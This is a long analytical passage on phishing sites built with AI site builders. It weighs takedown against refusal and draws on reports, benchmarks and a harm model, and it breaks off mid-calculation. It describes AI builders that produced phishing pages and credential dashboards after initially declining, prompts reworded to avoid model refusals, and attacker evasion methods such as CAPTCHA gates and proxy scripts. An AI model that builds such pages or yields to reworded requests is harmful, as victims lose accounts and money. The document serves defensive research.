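The phishing page gets a session cookie by passing everything the victim types to the real service as it arrives. After accepting the password, the real service requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the victim's phone. The phishing page shows the same prompt and forwards the code the victim enters. The service then issues the session cookie, which the attacker's server intercepts. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes how Tycoon 2FA sold this capability to customers with little technical skill, starting at $120 for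 ten days.

Resetting the password is no longer enough, because the attacker stays logged in unless the service also cancels the active sessions. Microsoft advises victims' organisations to do both, then check for login devices the attacker has added, email rules that hide or forward messages, and changes to payroll details. In another campaign Microsoft investigated, the attackers' software signed in about every 30 minutes to keep stolen sessions alive until someone revoked them. Sessions the attackers did not maintain expired after around 30 days. A phishing page that was online for four hours could therefore give an attacker access for weeks.

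These attackers can also act within minutes. ITPro's *Microsoft unveils wide-scale phishing campaign that circumvents MFA* reports that Microsoft saw attackers attempt financial fraud within five minutes of stealing a session. The security company eSentire, which sells rapid response to such attacks, gives a figure of 14 minutes, but it is unclear what it measures. Expert Insights' *Account Takeovers Surge 389% As Cybercrime Hits A 14-Minute Breach Window* presents it as the average across 100 Tycoon 2FA incidents, whereas eSentire's announcement on Business Wire says attackers create email forwarding rules "in as little as 14 minutes", which would make it the fastest case.

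Even if 14 minutes is the exception, a takedown that takes hours comes too late to help the first people whose sessions an attacker steals. If the Northmere page had worked this way, the attacker could have been inside the first customer's account by 10:50, more than two hours before the bank reported the site. Oest and colleagues' five-day average delay came from fraudulent payments at one financial company in 2018 and 2019, and two of the large attacks they examined already relayed logins in real time, so it would be unwise to count on a similar delay for work email accounts today.

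Takedown can still protect people who have not clicked yet, but there may be few left. Tycoon 2FA's customers often used a hostname for only 24 to 72 hours before replacing it, so a host that took a day to act would have left it working for much of the time they planned to use it. They also sent victims through intermediate pages on well-known services, including the website builder Wix. If the link in the email leads to such a page, the company hosting it can protect everyone who clicks the link later by removing the page, even though the page that steals the session is on a server the company doesn't control.

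## How takedown works on a platform that hosts what it generates

To take down a phishing page, a host has to learn of the page, confirm that it is phishing and disable it. It should then act on the account behind the page and look for copies. An AI site builder can do most of this faster than an ordinary host because it controls the code, the account and the hosting. It has less control over how soon it learns of the page, which can be the longest delay.

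### From the first signal to the last copy

In the Northmere example, the bank reported the site 2 hours and 24 minutes after the first victim, and the site came down an hour later. Acting on the report immediately would have brought it down only an hour sooner.

The signal can come from the builder's own scans, a member of the public, the imitated brand or a security company. Vercel, the web host behind the AI builder v0, breaks down its phishing cases by source in a transparency report under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. Of the 8,460 cases in which it took action, Vercel found 3,851 itself, using its own detection tools, and learned of the other 4,609, more than half, from outside. It counts cryptocurrency phishing separately, and there outsiders reported 266 of 284 cases. The figures cover everything Vercel hosts and seem to date from around 2024,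 so the split for AI-built pages may differ.

Outside reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. Across all kinds of violation, about 92% of the outside reports that led Vercel to act came by email. Fewer than 3% came through its "Reporter API", which is apparently a way for other organisations' software to file reports directly. A builder could save time by giving banks and security companies a channel like this, much as Namecheap did with its route for urgent reports.

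Most of the delay in verification comes from the number of reports. Cloudflare's investigators used to read every phishing complaint and look at the reported site themselves. As the company's customer base and phishing both grew, they could not keep up, and Cloudflare automated much of the assessment. Checking who is complaining also takes time. Lovable asks brand owners for their official web address and proof that they own the brand, which protects honest users from false complaints, but a bank may need a while to find the documents.

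Outsiders have trouble verifying a page on a shared platform because some of the usual clues are missing. Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026), in *PhiShark2026*, collected 33,387 scans of phishing pages between April and August 2026, 45% of them on free hosting. Outside free hosting, the age and registration of a domain are strong clues. Among the sites with a known registration date, 21% of phishing domains were at most a week old, while 91.5% of harmless domains were more than five years old. On a free host, these details describe the provider rather than the customer, so a phishing page that went up on vercel.app this morning has an old, reputable domain.

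The builder can instead use the age of the account and the project, the code, and the prompts. In a case as clear as the fake UPS site that posted card details to Telegram, software could suspend the page at once, with review afterwards.

Disabling the page should be the quickest step, but a visitor who already has it open can still submit the form unless the builder also shuts down the server code behind it. If the form sends its data straight to the attacker's server, the builder cannot stop those submissions.

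Custom domains are another weak point. According to Proofpoint, Lovable's paying customers can attach their own domains to sites that Lovable hosts. Lovable can remove such a site, but the attacker still controls the domain and can point it at a copy on another host. Links in emails already sent would then work again, and only the domain's registrar or registry could disable them permanently.

The platform can then act against the account. Vercel records a "service suspension" in 4,443 of its phishing cases, an "account restriction" in 3,606 and a "visibility restriction" in 411. These add up to the total, so Vercel seems to have counted one measure per case, with about 43% of cases ending in action against the account. It is unclear how many of the other attackers could still publish. Closing an account is more effective than removing one page, but a mistake does more harm because an honest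 customer loses every site at once.

A recent malware campaign shows how much the effect of closing an account can vary between platforms. The campaign advertised fake game cheats rather than phishing, but the hosts had the same problem of finding every page. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) counts 3,501 pages on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and small web apps, and 1,559 code repositories on GitHub. According to the Reput.io team's *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), the Hugging Face pages belonged to about 175 accounts and the GitHub repositories to 1,557. Closing one account would have removed about 20 pages on average on Hugging Face, but usually only one repository on GitHub. Both companies have since disabled the material.

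If a builder routinely closes whole accounts, attackers have a reason to open a new one for each page. Free hosting makes this easy. *How legitimate cloud platforms enable phishers to bypass MFA*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, notes that sign-up takes minutes and rarely involves an identity check, so one operator can create hundreds of accounts. The builder then has to connect the accounts through something they share, such as a payment card, a network address or the pages themselves.

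Comparing code is a poor way to find copies. Among the phishing pages Çolhak and colleagues collected outside free hosting, only 3.9% had exactly the same code as another page, while 50.6% had an identical screenshot and 89.7% an identical favicon, the small icon in the browser tab. But 20.6% of harmless sites also shared icons, so Çolhak and colleagues looked for combinations of screenshot and icon that appeared on at least two domains. This picked out 32.67% of the phishing pages and 2.07% of the harmless ones. A builder would compare new pages with confirmed phishing pages, which should produce fewer false matches.

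Generative tools make exact copies even rarer because the same prompt produces different code each time, as DeHarty (2026) points out in *Steal Smarter, Not Harder*, a report on Vercel for Cofense. But an attacker who regenerates a page may still want to send the stolen passwords to the same place, so a builder that searches its projects for that destination could find pages that look nothing alike.

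Some builders also let users copy each other's projects. The fake UPS site that Proofpoint found came from a Lovable project called "ups-flow-harvester". Anyone could copy, or "remix", the project and use a chat prompt to change the branding and where the data was sent. Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it, but removing an original doesn't necessarily remove its copies. A builder that records where each remix came from can find all the copies. It also has to be careful about whom it punishes, because a phisher can remix an honest user's site.

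### How attackers get around takedown

Phishing sites commonly use several tactics that make reports harder to verify. Cloudflare reports that RaccoonO365, a phishing service it helped disrupt, made visitors complete a CAPTCHA and checked for automated browsers before showing a fake Microsoft 365 login page. The service also disabled the keyboard shortcuts that open a browser's developer tools, to make the page harder to inspect. A reviewer who follows a reported link to such a site may see nothing suspicious and close the case.

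Many of the Lovable phishers put the CAPTCHA and the phishing form on different hosts, which is common on other platforms too. In 2025, the security company Trend Micro found fake CAPTCHA pages on 52 sites hosted by Vercel, 43 by Lovable and 3 by Netlify. The builder can tell from the code only that the puzzle forwards visitors elsewhere. Many legitimate pages do that too, so the builder has to follow the link to find out where it leads.

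Checking the link once may not be enough, because a builder page that passes at publication might lead to a phishing form an hour later. Lee and colleagues describe an Instagram-themed campaign that changed its redirect destinations nine times within 24 hours. Even after the builder removes its page, the attacker can reuse the form with new links. A company's power over a page also depends on the service it provides. Cloudflare explains in *Innovating to address streaming abuse* that it treats content it hosts differently from websites that only use its security and delivery services.

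Securelist describes a phishing attack that used Microsoft's real login page instead of a copy. The email led to a fake CAPTCHA on a hacked website, which collected the victim's email address and passed it to a page on Cloudflare's hosting. That page installed a script in the browser to route traffic through the attackers' server, then loaded the real login page inside a fake browser window that showed a genuine Microsoft address. A scan of the stored files for stolen logos or copied forms could easily miss this. The script is more distinctive, because it used a publicly available proxy library that few ordinary business websites need.

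Attackers can avoid the builder's takedown by exporting the code and hosting the page elsewhere, and some may not need a commercial builder. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, 2025), a report from the login company Okta, describes public copies of v0 on GitHub and instructions for building similar tools. Some attackers host their pages on IPFS, a network that spreads files over many computers. Two websites that give browsers access to IPFS accounted for about 13% of the phishing links in Securelist's count of cloud platforms. Blocking one such website leaves the page available through others.

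### What browser blocklists add and miss

A browser warning can protect people while a host is investigating, or if the host never acts. It also helps when the builder's page only forwards visitors to another address, because the browser checks that address too. But the blocklist has to contain the phishing address, and Google Safe Browsing listed only 18.41% of those that Lee and colleagues followed.

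The warnings were also slow. The median delay before Google listed an address was 5.80 hours, by which time about half of all the sites in the study were down. The mean delay was 4.53 days. The average varied by brand, from 20.9 hours for imitations of AT&T to 151 hours for those of Facebook. These times are only approximate, because Lee and colleagues also give medians of 4.89 hours for direct addresses and 5.73 hours for redirected ones, and the overall median cannot be higher than both.

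Lee and colleagues also report that 83.93% of the sites were down before Google listed them, which would make the blocklist nearly useless even for the sites it covers. But they seem to have compared each site's lifetime with the average listing delay of 4.53 days, rather than with the delay for that site. Their analysis of long-lived sites found that 16.44% of listed sites lasted longer than about 4.5 days, which almost matches the remaining 16.07%. A few very late listings raise the average, so many of the 83.93% may have been listed while they were still up.

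Redirection makes addresses harder for Google to catch. Lee and colleagues calculate that a redirected address was 8.24 times less likely to be on Google's list. They also found 1,994 groups of addresses that relied heavily on redirection. Google had listed at least one address from only 189 of these groups, and the final destination in only 29. In PhishTime, an earlier experiment from 2020, researchers launched harmless imitation phishing sites, timed the warnings, and found that evasive pages took longer to be listed.

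Coverage of 18% seems inconsistent with the year-long study by Oest and colleagues, which found that the success of attacks on browsers with built-in warnings fell by more than 90% within about seven hours of detection. The main reason may be that Lee and colleagues count addresses, while Oest and colleagues count victims. A blocklist that catches the few large campaigns but misses thousands of pages nobody visits will cover a small share of addresses and still protect most potential victims. Oest and colleagues also studied a single large company, and Google may have been quicker to find sites impersonating that company.

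Blocklists have to add phishing sites on a site builder one subdomain at a time because, as Securelist points out, blocking the whole shared domain would also block the legitimate sites on it. In the year to July 2026, Kaspersky's products blocked 224,984 such subdomains on cloud platforms and networks like IPFS. When a builder takes down a page that forwards visitors to a phishing page hosted elsewhere, it can send the phishing page's address to blocklists, so that people are warned about the page the builder cannot remove.

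### Lovable

Lovable is the best-documented case of attackers using an AI site builder. Proofpoint detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable addresses in email every month from February 2025. The figure counts addresses, of which one site can have many, and includes malware and other fraud as well as phishing. One campaign in February 2025 sent hundreds of thousands of messages and reached more than 5,000 organisations. The links led to a maths puzzle on Lovable and then to a fake Microsoft login page run with the Tycoon phishing kit.

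When Proofpoint reported its findings, Lovable matched some of them to a group of phishing sites that its safety team had already discovered, and the rest were new to it. Lovable took down one group of hundreds of domains "the same week". This is a poor guide to takedown speed because Proofpoint doesn't say when that week began, and some of the sites may have been catching victims for much longer.

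Lovable's free accounts used to put few obstacles in a phisher's way. In July 2025 the company strengthened both refusal and takedown. It introduced a detection system that tries to stop malicious projects while the user is still writing prompts, and it began scanning published sites daily. It also told Proofpoint that it planned further measures that autumn to identify fraudulent accounts.

Andriushchenko, Lovable's head of security, wrote in August 2025 that automated checks blocked about 1,000 projects a day and that staff had taken down more than 300 sites in two weeks. That is nearly 50 blocked projects for every site staff removed. The ratio overstates how much phishing the checks prevented, because the figures cover every kind of policy violation and one persistent user could account for many blocked projects. The 300 may also leave out sites that the daily scans removed automatically.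 Even so, Lovable might have had many more live sites to deal with if it had relied on takedown alone.

Lovable later added Guardio's scans of newly published sites, which also look for "bridge pages", pages that lead visitors to something illicit. Guardio says the scans have prevented millions of harmful visits but doesn't explain how it got this number. Guardio sells the scanning engine, so it has an interest in reporting a large number.

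There is little outside evidence on whether these measures worked. Trend Micro saw a new surge in fake CAPTCHA pages in August 2025, a month after Lovable's first changes, but did not break it down by platform. Kaspersky's Securelist ranked the cloud domains with the most phishing links between August 2025 and July 2026. The tenth domain had 1.0% of the links, and lovable.app was not in the top ten. This could mean that Lovable hosts relatively little phishing, but it is uncertain whether the analysis covered Lovable, which may also host fewer sites overall than the platforms in the top ten.

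### Vercel, Hugging Face and Tencent

Vercel's domain came second in the same ranking, behind Cloudflare Pages, with 13.8% of the phishing links. Most customers use Vercel to host code they wrote or generated elsewhere, so this share includes much more than the output of v0. De la Hoz reported in July 2025 that attackers had used v0 to copy the login pages of several brands, including one of Okta's customers. Vercel restricted access to the sites Okta had identified and worked with Okta on ways to report others, but De la Hoz gives no times for either step.

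The attackers in that case had also stored the brands' logos on Vercel, which helps hide the page from the server-log method that Oest and colleagues used. But it also helps Vercel search for copies, because the company can look for the same image files across its service.

v0 was still producing such pages ten months later, in May 2026, when DeHarty had it build a realistic Microsoft sign-in page from a text prompt. DeHarty did this without an account, although the tool requested one when the page was finished. By then, Cofense had seen criminals use Vercel for fake job interviews with companies including Nike, Adidas and Ferrari. These scams typically began with a calendar invitation and ended at a fake Facebook or Google login page. Cofense also reports that phishing on Vercel has grown significantly since 2022, but its count again includes pages made without v0.

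Vercel restricted the account in thousands of phishing cases, which DeHarty overlooks in saying that nothing stops an attacker from building a new site after Vercel takes one down. But an attacker can open another free account and rebuild the page with a few prompts in v0, so the restriction may delay them by little more than the time it takes to sign up again.

On Hugging Face, anyone can publish a small web app, called a Space, and an AI tool called DeepSite can write one from a prompt. *Hackers used Hugging Face’s AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages on Spaces, 29 of them built with DeepSite. They imitated Microsoft, PayPal and 26 other brands. According to *Reputation Radar #22*, attackers had asked DeepSite in plain words to hide the pages from search engines and automated browsers. Some also wanted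 the page to reject the first password, so that the victim would type it again.

A builder that checked prompts like these would find verification easy. An honest developer might want to keep a draft out of Google, but hardly needs a Microsoft login page that hides from scanners and rejects the first password entered. The builder also receives the prompt before it creates the page, so the prompt would be just as useful for refusing the request.

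The Hugging Face case is the only one of the four with a date for both the report and the result. Aikido reported the pages on 16 October 2026, and *Reputation Radar #22* says they were all paused or offline by 29 October. So none of the 42 pages stayed up for more than thirteen days after the report, and many may have gone down much sooner. The attackers may have removed some themselves. But a page that lasted the full thirteen days would have outlasted roughly 95% of the sites that Lee and colleagues followed, even though the company hosting it had received a direct report.

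Least is known about Tencent's EdgeOne Pages, a service for building and publishing web apps with AI. *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (Davison, 2026) reports that Kaspersky detected more than 8,000 phishing emails linked to the service in 30 days, in English, Korean and Russian. The emails warned employees that their email password would expire in 48 hours and linked to a plain form for entering it. The number of phishing pages is unknown, and all the emails could have led to the same one. The article includes no response from Tencent and doesn't mention safeguards or takedowns.

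As of early December 2026, Lovable, Vercel, Hugging Face and Tencent do not appear to have published measured takedown times for phishing. The closest available figure is Lovable's promise to act within 24 hours, with active phishing first. European law may eventually produce better data. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), online services must publish moderation data at least once a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026.

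Some hosts already include response times in their transparency reports. DataWeb Global's *DSA Transparency Report 2024* has a column for the median time to act on each category of notice. Vercel's report leaves the same measure blank. The company explains that it would have to group the times by EU member state but doesn't record where reports come from. It wouldn't need locations to calculate a single median for all phishing reports.

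## Refusal at generation and checks before publication

Before a phishing page goes live, the model can refuse the request, a separate classifier can block it, or a scan can stop the finished project from going public. Each relies on different evidence of what the user intends.

### The evidence behind each defence

Nearly every online shop has a login page, and most are harmless. A login page becomes a phishing page when it carries another company's brand and sends passwords to a stranger. Either feature alone can be legitimate. A price-comparison site shows the logos of many banks, and a florist's order form may send orders to a private Gmail address. An AI site builder can be fairly confident that a page is for phishing only when it has evidence of both features, which it rarely has early in a project.

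Trained refusal works best against people who admit what they are doing. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a test in which ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly refused to write emails when the request made clear that the aim was to defraud older people. Most phishers have no reason to be this open, though some are, like those who asked Hugging Face's DeepSite to hide their pages from automated browsers.

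Refusal also has to hold throughout a project. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews earlier refusal tests, including RMCBench (2024), in which 11 models refused only 28.71% of requests for malicious code. They refused 40.36% of requests that described the code in words, but 11.52% of those that started from existing code. The models are long out of date and the test was not specific to phishing. Still, the gap is a concern for site builders, where nearly every request after the first changes existing code.

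The builder can update a separate classifier without retraining the model, but the classifier has no more evidence than the model and may react to wording alone. For example, *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used five models to label a large collection of prompts, and the company running one of them rejected 123 prompts before they reached the model, including 115 from a single set of 520. The models were only asked to sort the prompts, so the filter seems to have blocked legitimate research because the text looked dangerous.

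A scan of the finished project can show where it sends passwords, and it covers code that the user pasted in, which the model never had a chance to refuse. The destination is often easy to find. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits from 2020 to 2023. Among the 732 from a security company's daily feed, 42.9% contained the access code for a Telegram bot, which sends the attacker whatever victims type. Few honest businesses collect passwords that way. Gmail addresses, which appeared in 299 of the kits, are weaker evidence because many small businesses use them too.

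Scans that judge a page by its appearance do much worse. When Ji and colleagues tested Phishpedia, a research tool that recognises imitated brands by their logos, it flagged 53.1% of the pages from real phishing kits but only 15.5% of the AI-written ones. Kits come with copies of the real logo, while the models had to redraw it and usually failed. The brand's name appeared on 84.4% of the AI-written pages, so a scan that looked for a company's name next to a password box would have had far more evidence to use.

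Comparing a page's code with that of known phishing pages is also unreliable on a site builder. Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh (2022), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains*, studied 17 free website builders of the older drag-and-drop kind. On Weebly, the code of phishing and legitimate pages had a median similarity of 79.4%, because both came from the same templates. AI builders may have the same problem. In Ji and colleagues' study, 73% of the pages belonged to their model's largest group of near-identical pages. A scanner trained on such pages might learn to detect which model wrote a page rather than whether the page is phishing.

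### Guardio's benchmark of April 2025

The best-known test of refusal by an AI site builder is Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025). The testers posed as a novice scammer who wanted to send text messages linking to a fake Microsoft login page. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable the same scripted prompts, with set follow-ups that depended on whether the platform complied. After the opening request, they asked for help with the look of the page, avoiding detection, hosting, collecting passwords and writing the messages. They scored each answer by how useful it would be to a scammer, with a maximum total of 380 points, then converted the total to a scale on which 10 means the platform resisted completely.

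*Lovable AI VibeScamming* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports scores of 8.0 for ChatGPT, 4.3 for Claude and 1.8 for Lovable. ChatGPT refused the opening request and never produced a recognisable copy of Microsoft's page, though it eventually supplied some basic code. Claude also refused at first but wrote most parts of the scam after further prompting. Lovable immediately built a convincing page and put it online. It declined to store the stolen passwords when first asked, but later did so and added an unrequested dashboard for viewing them.

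The scores depend partly on each product's features, not only on how readily it refuses. Out of 20 points for helping a scammer with hosting, Lovable got 19, Claude 11 and ChatGPT 4. Lovable scored so high because it hosts everything it builds, while the other two could only recommend hosts. The benchmark gave no credit for takedown, so Lovable would have received the same score if it had removed the page five minutes later. The fake page's address contained the word "login" and a misspelling of "Microsoft", which a simple check of site names could have caught before publication.

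Guardio Labs planned to add more platforms, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a second round. For *Scamlexity*, a later test of AI agents that shop for their users, Guardio created a convincing fake Walmart store with a single prompt to Lovable. That is one example, not a new score. The 2025 figures also predate the checks that Lovable began introducing that July, so they provide little evidence of how its service would perform today.

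### How often models write a working phishing page

Ji and colleagues published a much larger test in October 2026. They sent 30,192 prompts to 14 models, asking for imitations of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo. Some prompts included a screenshot of the real login page or its code. The models produced output for 96.8% of the prompts, and 96.2% of that output displayed as a website. The researchers' software then typed made-up login details into each page and checked whether the code saved them. It did on 10,889 pages, or 38.7% of those that displayed.

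About 84% of the study's prompts never used the word "phishing". They asked, for example, for a website that looked like Facebook, and the researchers had reworded many of them to avoid refusals. The other 16% used the word but went only to four "uncensored" models, which people have modified to remove their refusals. The 96.8% figure is therefore not the share of phishing requests that AI models accept, and the study doesn't show how often a mainstream model would agree to an open request for a phishing page.

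Adding up the counts for the four brands gives a clearer picture of how the models differed. These figures cover only the prompts that did not mention phishing:

| Model | Prompts that produced output | Pages that named the brand | Pages that saved the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 81% | 10% | 34% |
| GPT 4.1 | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemini | 99% | 97% | 71% |
| Llama 4 | 99.9% | 81% | 79% |
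| Qwen 3 | 99% | 94% | 50% |
| Four uncensored models | 99.9% | 85% | 20% |

GPT 5 refused nearly a fifth of the prompts, most often those about Wells Fargo. When it answered, it usually wrote a generic login page that left out the brand. In 347 cases its code forwarded visitors to another site without saving the password. Ji and colleagues suggest that this may limit the harm but don't claim to know why it happens. A generic page can be better than a flat refusal because a student gets a working form to learn from, while a phisher still has to add the bank's name, which gives the builder another chance to catch the project.

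Real phishing kits did better than the average model. Of 64 kits aimed at the same four brands, 37 (57.8%) worked. That figure probably understates their quality, because 13 of the 64 couldn't be tested without the address for stolen passwords, which the buyer is supposed to fill in. Excluding those 13, the success rate is 73%, and only GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 beat it. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested whether generated pages saved passwords to a file, but tested whether kits sent them to the attacker.

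An AI site builder might produce working phishing pages more often than these models did on their own. The most common failure, which affected 7,061 pages, was a form that appeared to work but saved nothing. Builders like Lovable provide a database and connect the form to it, because their honest customers need working forms. But many of the pages would not have fooled a careful visitor. Participants who compared the pages with the real sites rated their similarity 2.02 out of 5 on average, and even GPT 4.1's pages averaged only 3.05.

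### Where refused attackers can go

The obvious alternative for an attacker the AI refuses is a phishing kit. Ousat and colleagues obtained 589 of their kits from public repositories, so an attacker may not have to pay for one. Many are crude, though, with 21.8% containing no measures to avoid detection.

Paid services do more of the phisher's work. According to Malwarebytes, the subscription product BlueKit offered 176 templates imitating 97 brands as of September 2026. Criminal services now also have their own AI tools. *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026) describes Athena StealthRoute, which has an "AI Studio" for writing lures and the harmless pages that the service shows to security scanners. The security company Abnormal AI found about 89,700 messages containing the service's links in six months. However, Athena StealthRoute's customers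 still have to get the password-stealing page elsewhere.

Uncensored models are a weaker alternative. In Ji and colleagues' test, they answered almost every prompt, but only about 20% of their pages worked, or 29% when the prompt openly mentioned phishing. The researchers caution that these were all small models, and a stronger uncensored one could do much better. For now, an attacker refused by a mainstream model would probably do better with a phishing kit than with an uncensored model.

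The attacker could also try another builder. Saha Roy and colleagues point out that someone blocked on one free website builder can move to the next at no cost. Trying another AI model also takes little time or money, since Gemini took an average of 22 seconds and a fifth of a cent to write a page in Ji and colleagues' test. One company's refusals may therefore achieve little unless its competitors also refuse.

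Some evidence of this kind of displacement comes from the market for domain names. The company Freenom stopped giving away domains in early 2023. The number of its domains that attackers had registered for phishing fell from 10,931 in 2022 to 52 in 2024, according to *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025). Phishing on China's .cn domains rose at the same time. Some of Freenom's former users probably moved there, but the figures don't track individual attackers, so others may have given up.

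*INFERMAL* (2025) found a similar pattern across many domain sellers. Free extras such as web hosting were associated with 88% more phishing domains, and strict registration rules with 63% less abuse. This suggests that attackers care about small differences in cost and effort. That is encouraging for a company that wants phishers to leave, but the comparison cannot show whether total phishing falls when they do.

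Takedown also causes displacement. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) follows two rounds of police seizures against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Many sellers came back on new domains, 76% of which closely resembled the old ones, and they returned faster after the second round. A takedown may set a phisher back further, because a phisher has to send out new lures, while these sellers had regular customers looking for them.

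The main argument for refusal despite these alternatives is that extra effort deters novices. The best evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of discussions about AI on cybercrime forums from the release of ChatGPT to July 2026. The researchers used software to sort the threads by topic and read several thousand themselves. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around the safeguards of mainstream models were hard to find and often stopped working within days. Many turned to open models they could run themselves, which were slower and less capable and needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues were sceptical of many claims about AI and crime, but they concluded that safeguards make large-scale misuse by novices harder.

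Other findings by Hughes and colleagues make this less encouraging for phishing. Novices had little use for AI coding tools because ready-made scripts were easier, so refusing them an AI-written page may change nothing. One forum user who otherwise advised against relying on AI for code thought it could be good enough for phishing. Hughes and colleagues also say that safeguards "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers". They studied only forums that anyone can join, while the more professional fraud groups probably talk in private.

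Refusal is most likely to prevent harm when the attacker is a novice who has no phishing kit and was counting on the AI builder to provide the page, the server and the web address together. It probably does little against a criminal who already pays for a phishing service. Nobody seems to have tracked what users did after a refusal, so the size of each group is unknown.

### The cost of false alarms

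All of these defences sometimes stop honest users, and because honest users are so numerous, even a low error rate affects many of them. Suppose a builder's users create 100,000 projects a day, of which 0.5% are malicious. The builder has a check that catches 95% of the malicious projects and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious projects | 475 | 25 | 500 |
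| Honest projects | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| All projects | 1,470 | 98,530 | 100,000 |

Only 475 of the 1,470 flags (32%) are correct, so more than two-thirds of the people the check stops have done nothing wrong, even though it wrongly flags only one honest project in a hundred.

Catching more phishing would hardly change the share of flags that are right. If the check caught 99% of malicious projects, 33% of its flags would be right. Cutting the rate of false flags from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, because the check would flag only about 100 honest projects a day and 83% of its flags would be right. The share also depends on how many malicious projects reach the check. If the model's refusals had already removed 400 of the 500 malicious projects, the original check would catch 95 of the rest and still flag 995 honest ones, so only 9% of its flags would be right.

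The error rates in this example are invented, but published results suggest they are fair to current tools. Saha Roy and colleagues' classifier was 97% accurate on websites. If it made mistakes equally often on phishing and honest pages, it would flag 2,985 honest projects a day in the example, and only 14% of its flags would be right. The researchers also picked 5,000 web addresses that at least two security tools had flagged, and reviewers could confirm only 4,656 as phishing.

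Some results look much better. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. But a test this small cannot rule out a false-alarm rate that would matter at this scale. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an error that never occurs in n trials could still have a true rate as high as 3/n. Even if all 381 emails had been honest, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.8%, or nearly 800 wrongly flagged projects a day.

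Lovable reported blocking about 1,000 projects a day in August 2025, which is similar to the total in the example. The company did not say how many of those projects were legitimate, so the figure is not evidence of how accurate its checks are.

How much these mistakes matter depends on what the builder does with a flag. Suppose a wrongly refused user, whose time is worth $30 an hour, spends five minutes rewording the request. Each mistake then costs $2.50, and 995 of them cost about $2,500. Suppose instead that the builder wrongly removes a live shop that earns $500 a day and takes two days to resolve the appeal. The owner loses $1,000, as much as 400 wrongly refused users lose together, and some customers may never return. A builder should therefore require much stronger evidence to remove an established site than to refuse a request.

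But a wrongful refusal does little harm only if the user can reword the request and carry on. If an honest user can do that in five minutes, so can many attackers. A refusal that holds however the user rewords the request stops more phishing, but the security trainer or the bank's contractor then loses the whole project. Refusal can be hard for attackers to get past and still do little harm to honest users only if the builder has some other way to tell them apart, such as proof that the user works for the bank.

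Holding a suspicious project for review before publication avoids part of this problem. An honest owner gets a delay instead of a refusal, and no customers lose access to a working site. The main drawback is the staff time required. If each review takes five minutes, the 1,470 flags in the example would take 122.5 hours a day, which is the work of about 15 people on eight-hour shifts. The builder could reduce the number of reviews by scanning only projects that users try to publish.

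## A calculation of when takedown could replace refusal

A builder that stops refusing requests lets more phishing pages go live, but it also keeps some attackers on a service where it can remove their pages. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the builder removes pages and on what refused attackers do next. The model below combines both effects as an illustration, not a published result, and several of its inputs are guesses. It counts only harm to phishing victims and leaves out the harm that mistakes cause honest users.

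### The share of victims reached by a given hour

Let F(T) be the share of a campaign's victims who have visited the page T hours after the first victim. In the timeline of Oest and colleagues, about 63% had visited after roughly nine hours, and the last victim came at about hour 21. That works out at 7% an hour for nine hours, then about 3.1% an hour for the next twelve:

- From the first victim to hour 9, F(T) = 0.07 × T.
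- From hour 9 to hour 21, F(T) = 0.63 + 0.031 × (T − 9).
- After hour 21, F(T) = 1.

T is measured from the first victim, so it includes the time the builder takes to learn of the page. The Northmere page came down one hour after the bank's report but 3.4 hours after the first victim, so F(T) is about 24%. A builder that took 24 hours to take down each page would protect nobody in a campaign of this length.

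The straight lines are a simplification. Oest and colleagues found that attackers sent their emails in large spikes, so victims probably arrive in bursts too. Browser warnings and ordinary takedowns must also have cut some campaigns short during the study, and without them more victims would have arrived late. F(T) may therefore overstate the share who arrive by a given hour.

### Harm with takedown, refusal or both

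The model has three other inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Value in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Share of phishing attempts the builder stops before publication | 0.5 | Guess |
| d | Share of a stopped campaign's harm that happens elsewhere instead | 0.5 | Guess |
| k | Replacement sites per takedown, on the same builder | 0 | Guess |

Let total harm be 1 if the builder does nothing and every campaign runs its course.

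With takedown alone, each campaign reaches a share F(T) of its victims before removal, and each of its k replacement sites does the same. Total harm is therefore (1 + k)F(T).

Refusal here includes pre-publication checks. With refusal alone, a share 1 − q of attempts gets through and does full harm. The builder stops the remaining share q, but those attempts still cause harm of qd elsewhere. The total harm is 1 − q + qd, or 1 − q(1 − d).

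With both, the attempts that get past refusal face takedown, so total harm is (1 − q)(1 + k)F(T) + qd.

Subtracting this from the harm with takedown alone gives q[(1 + k)F(T) − d]. Adding refusal to takedown therefore lowers total harm only if d is less than (1 + k)F(T). Refusing an attacker protects the people who would have reached the page before its removal but exposes the people the attacker catches elsewhere, so it is worthwhile only if the first group is larger.

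The condition doesn't contain q, which affects how much difference refusal makes but not whether it helps. This is useful because q is very uncertain. Refusals stopped only about 3% of the prompts in the tests by Ji and colleagues, but a builder's own filters could stop many more.

With no replacement sites, each value of d has a break-even takedown time:

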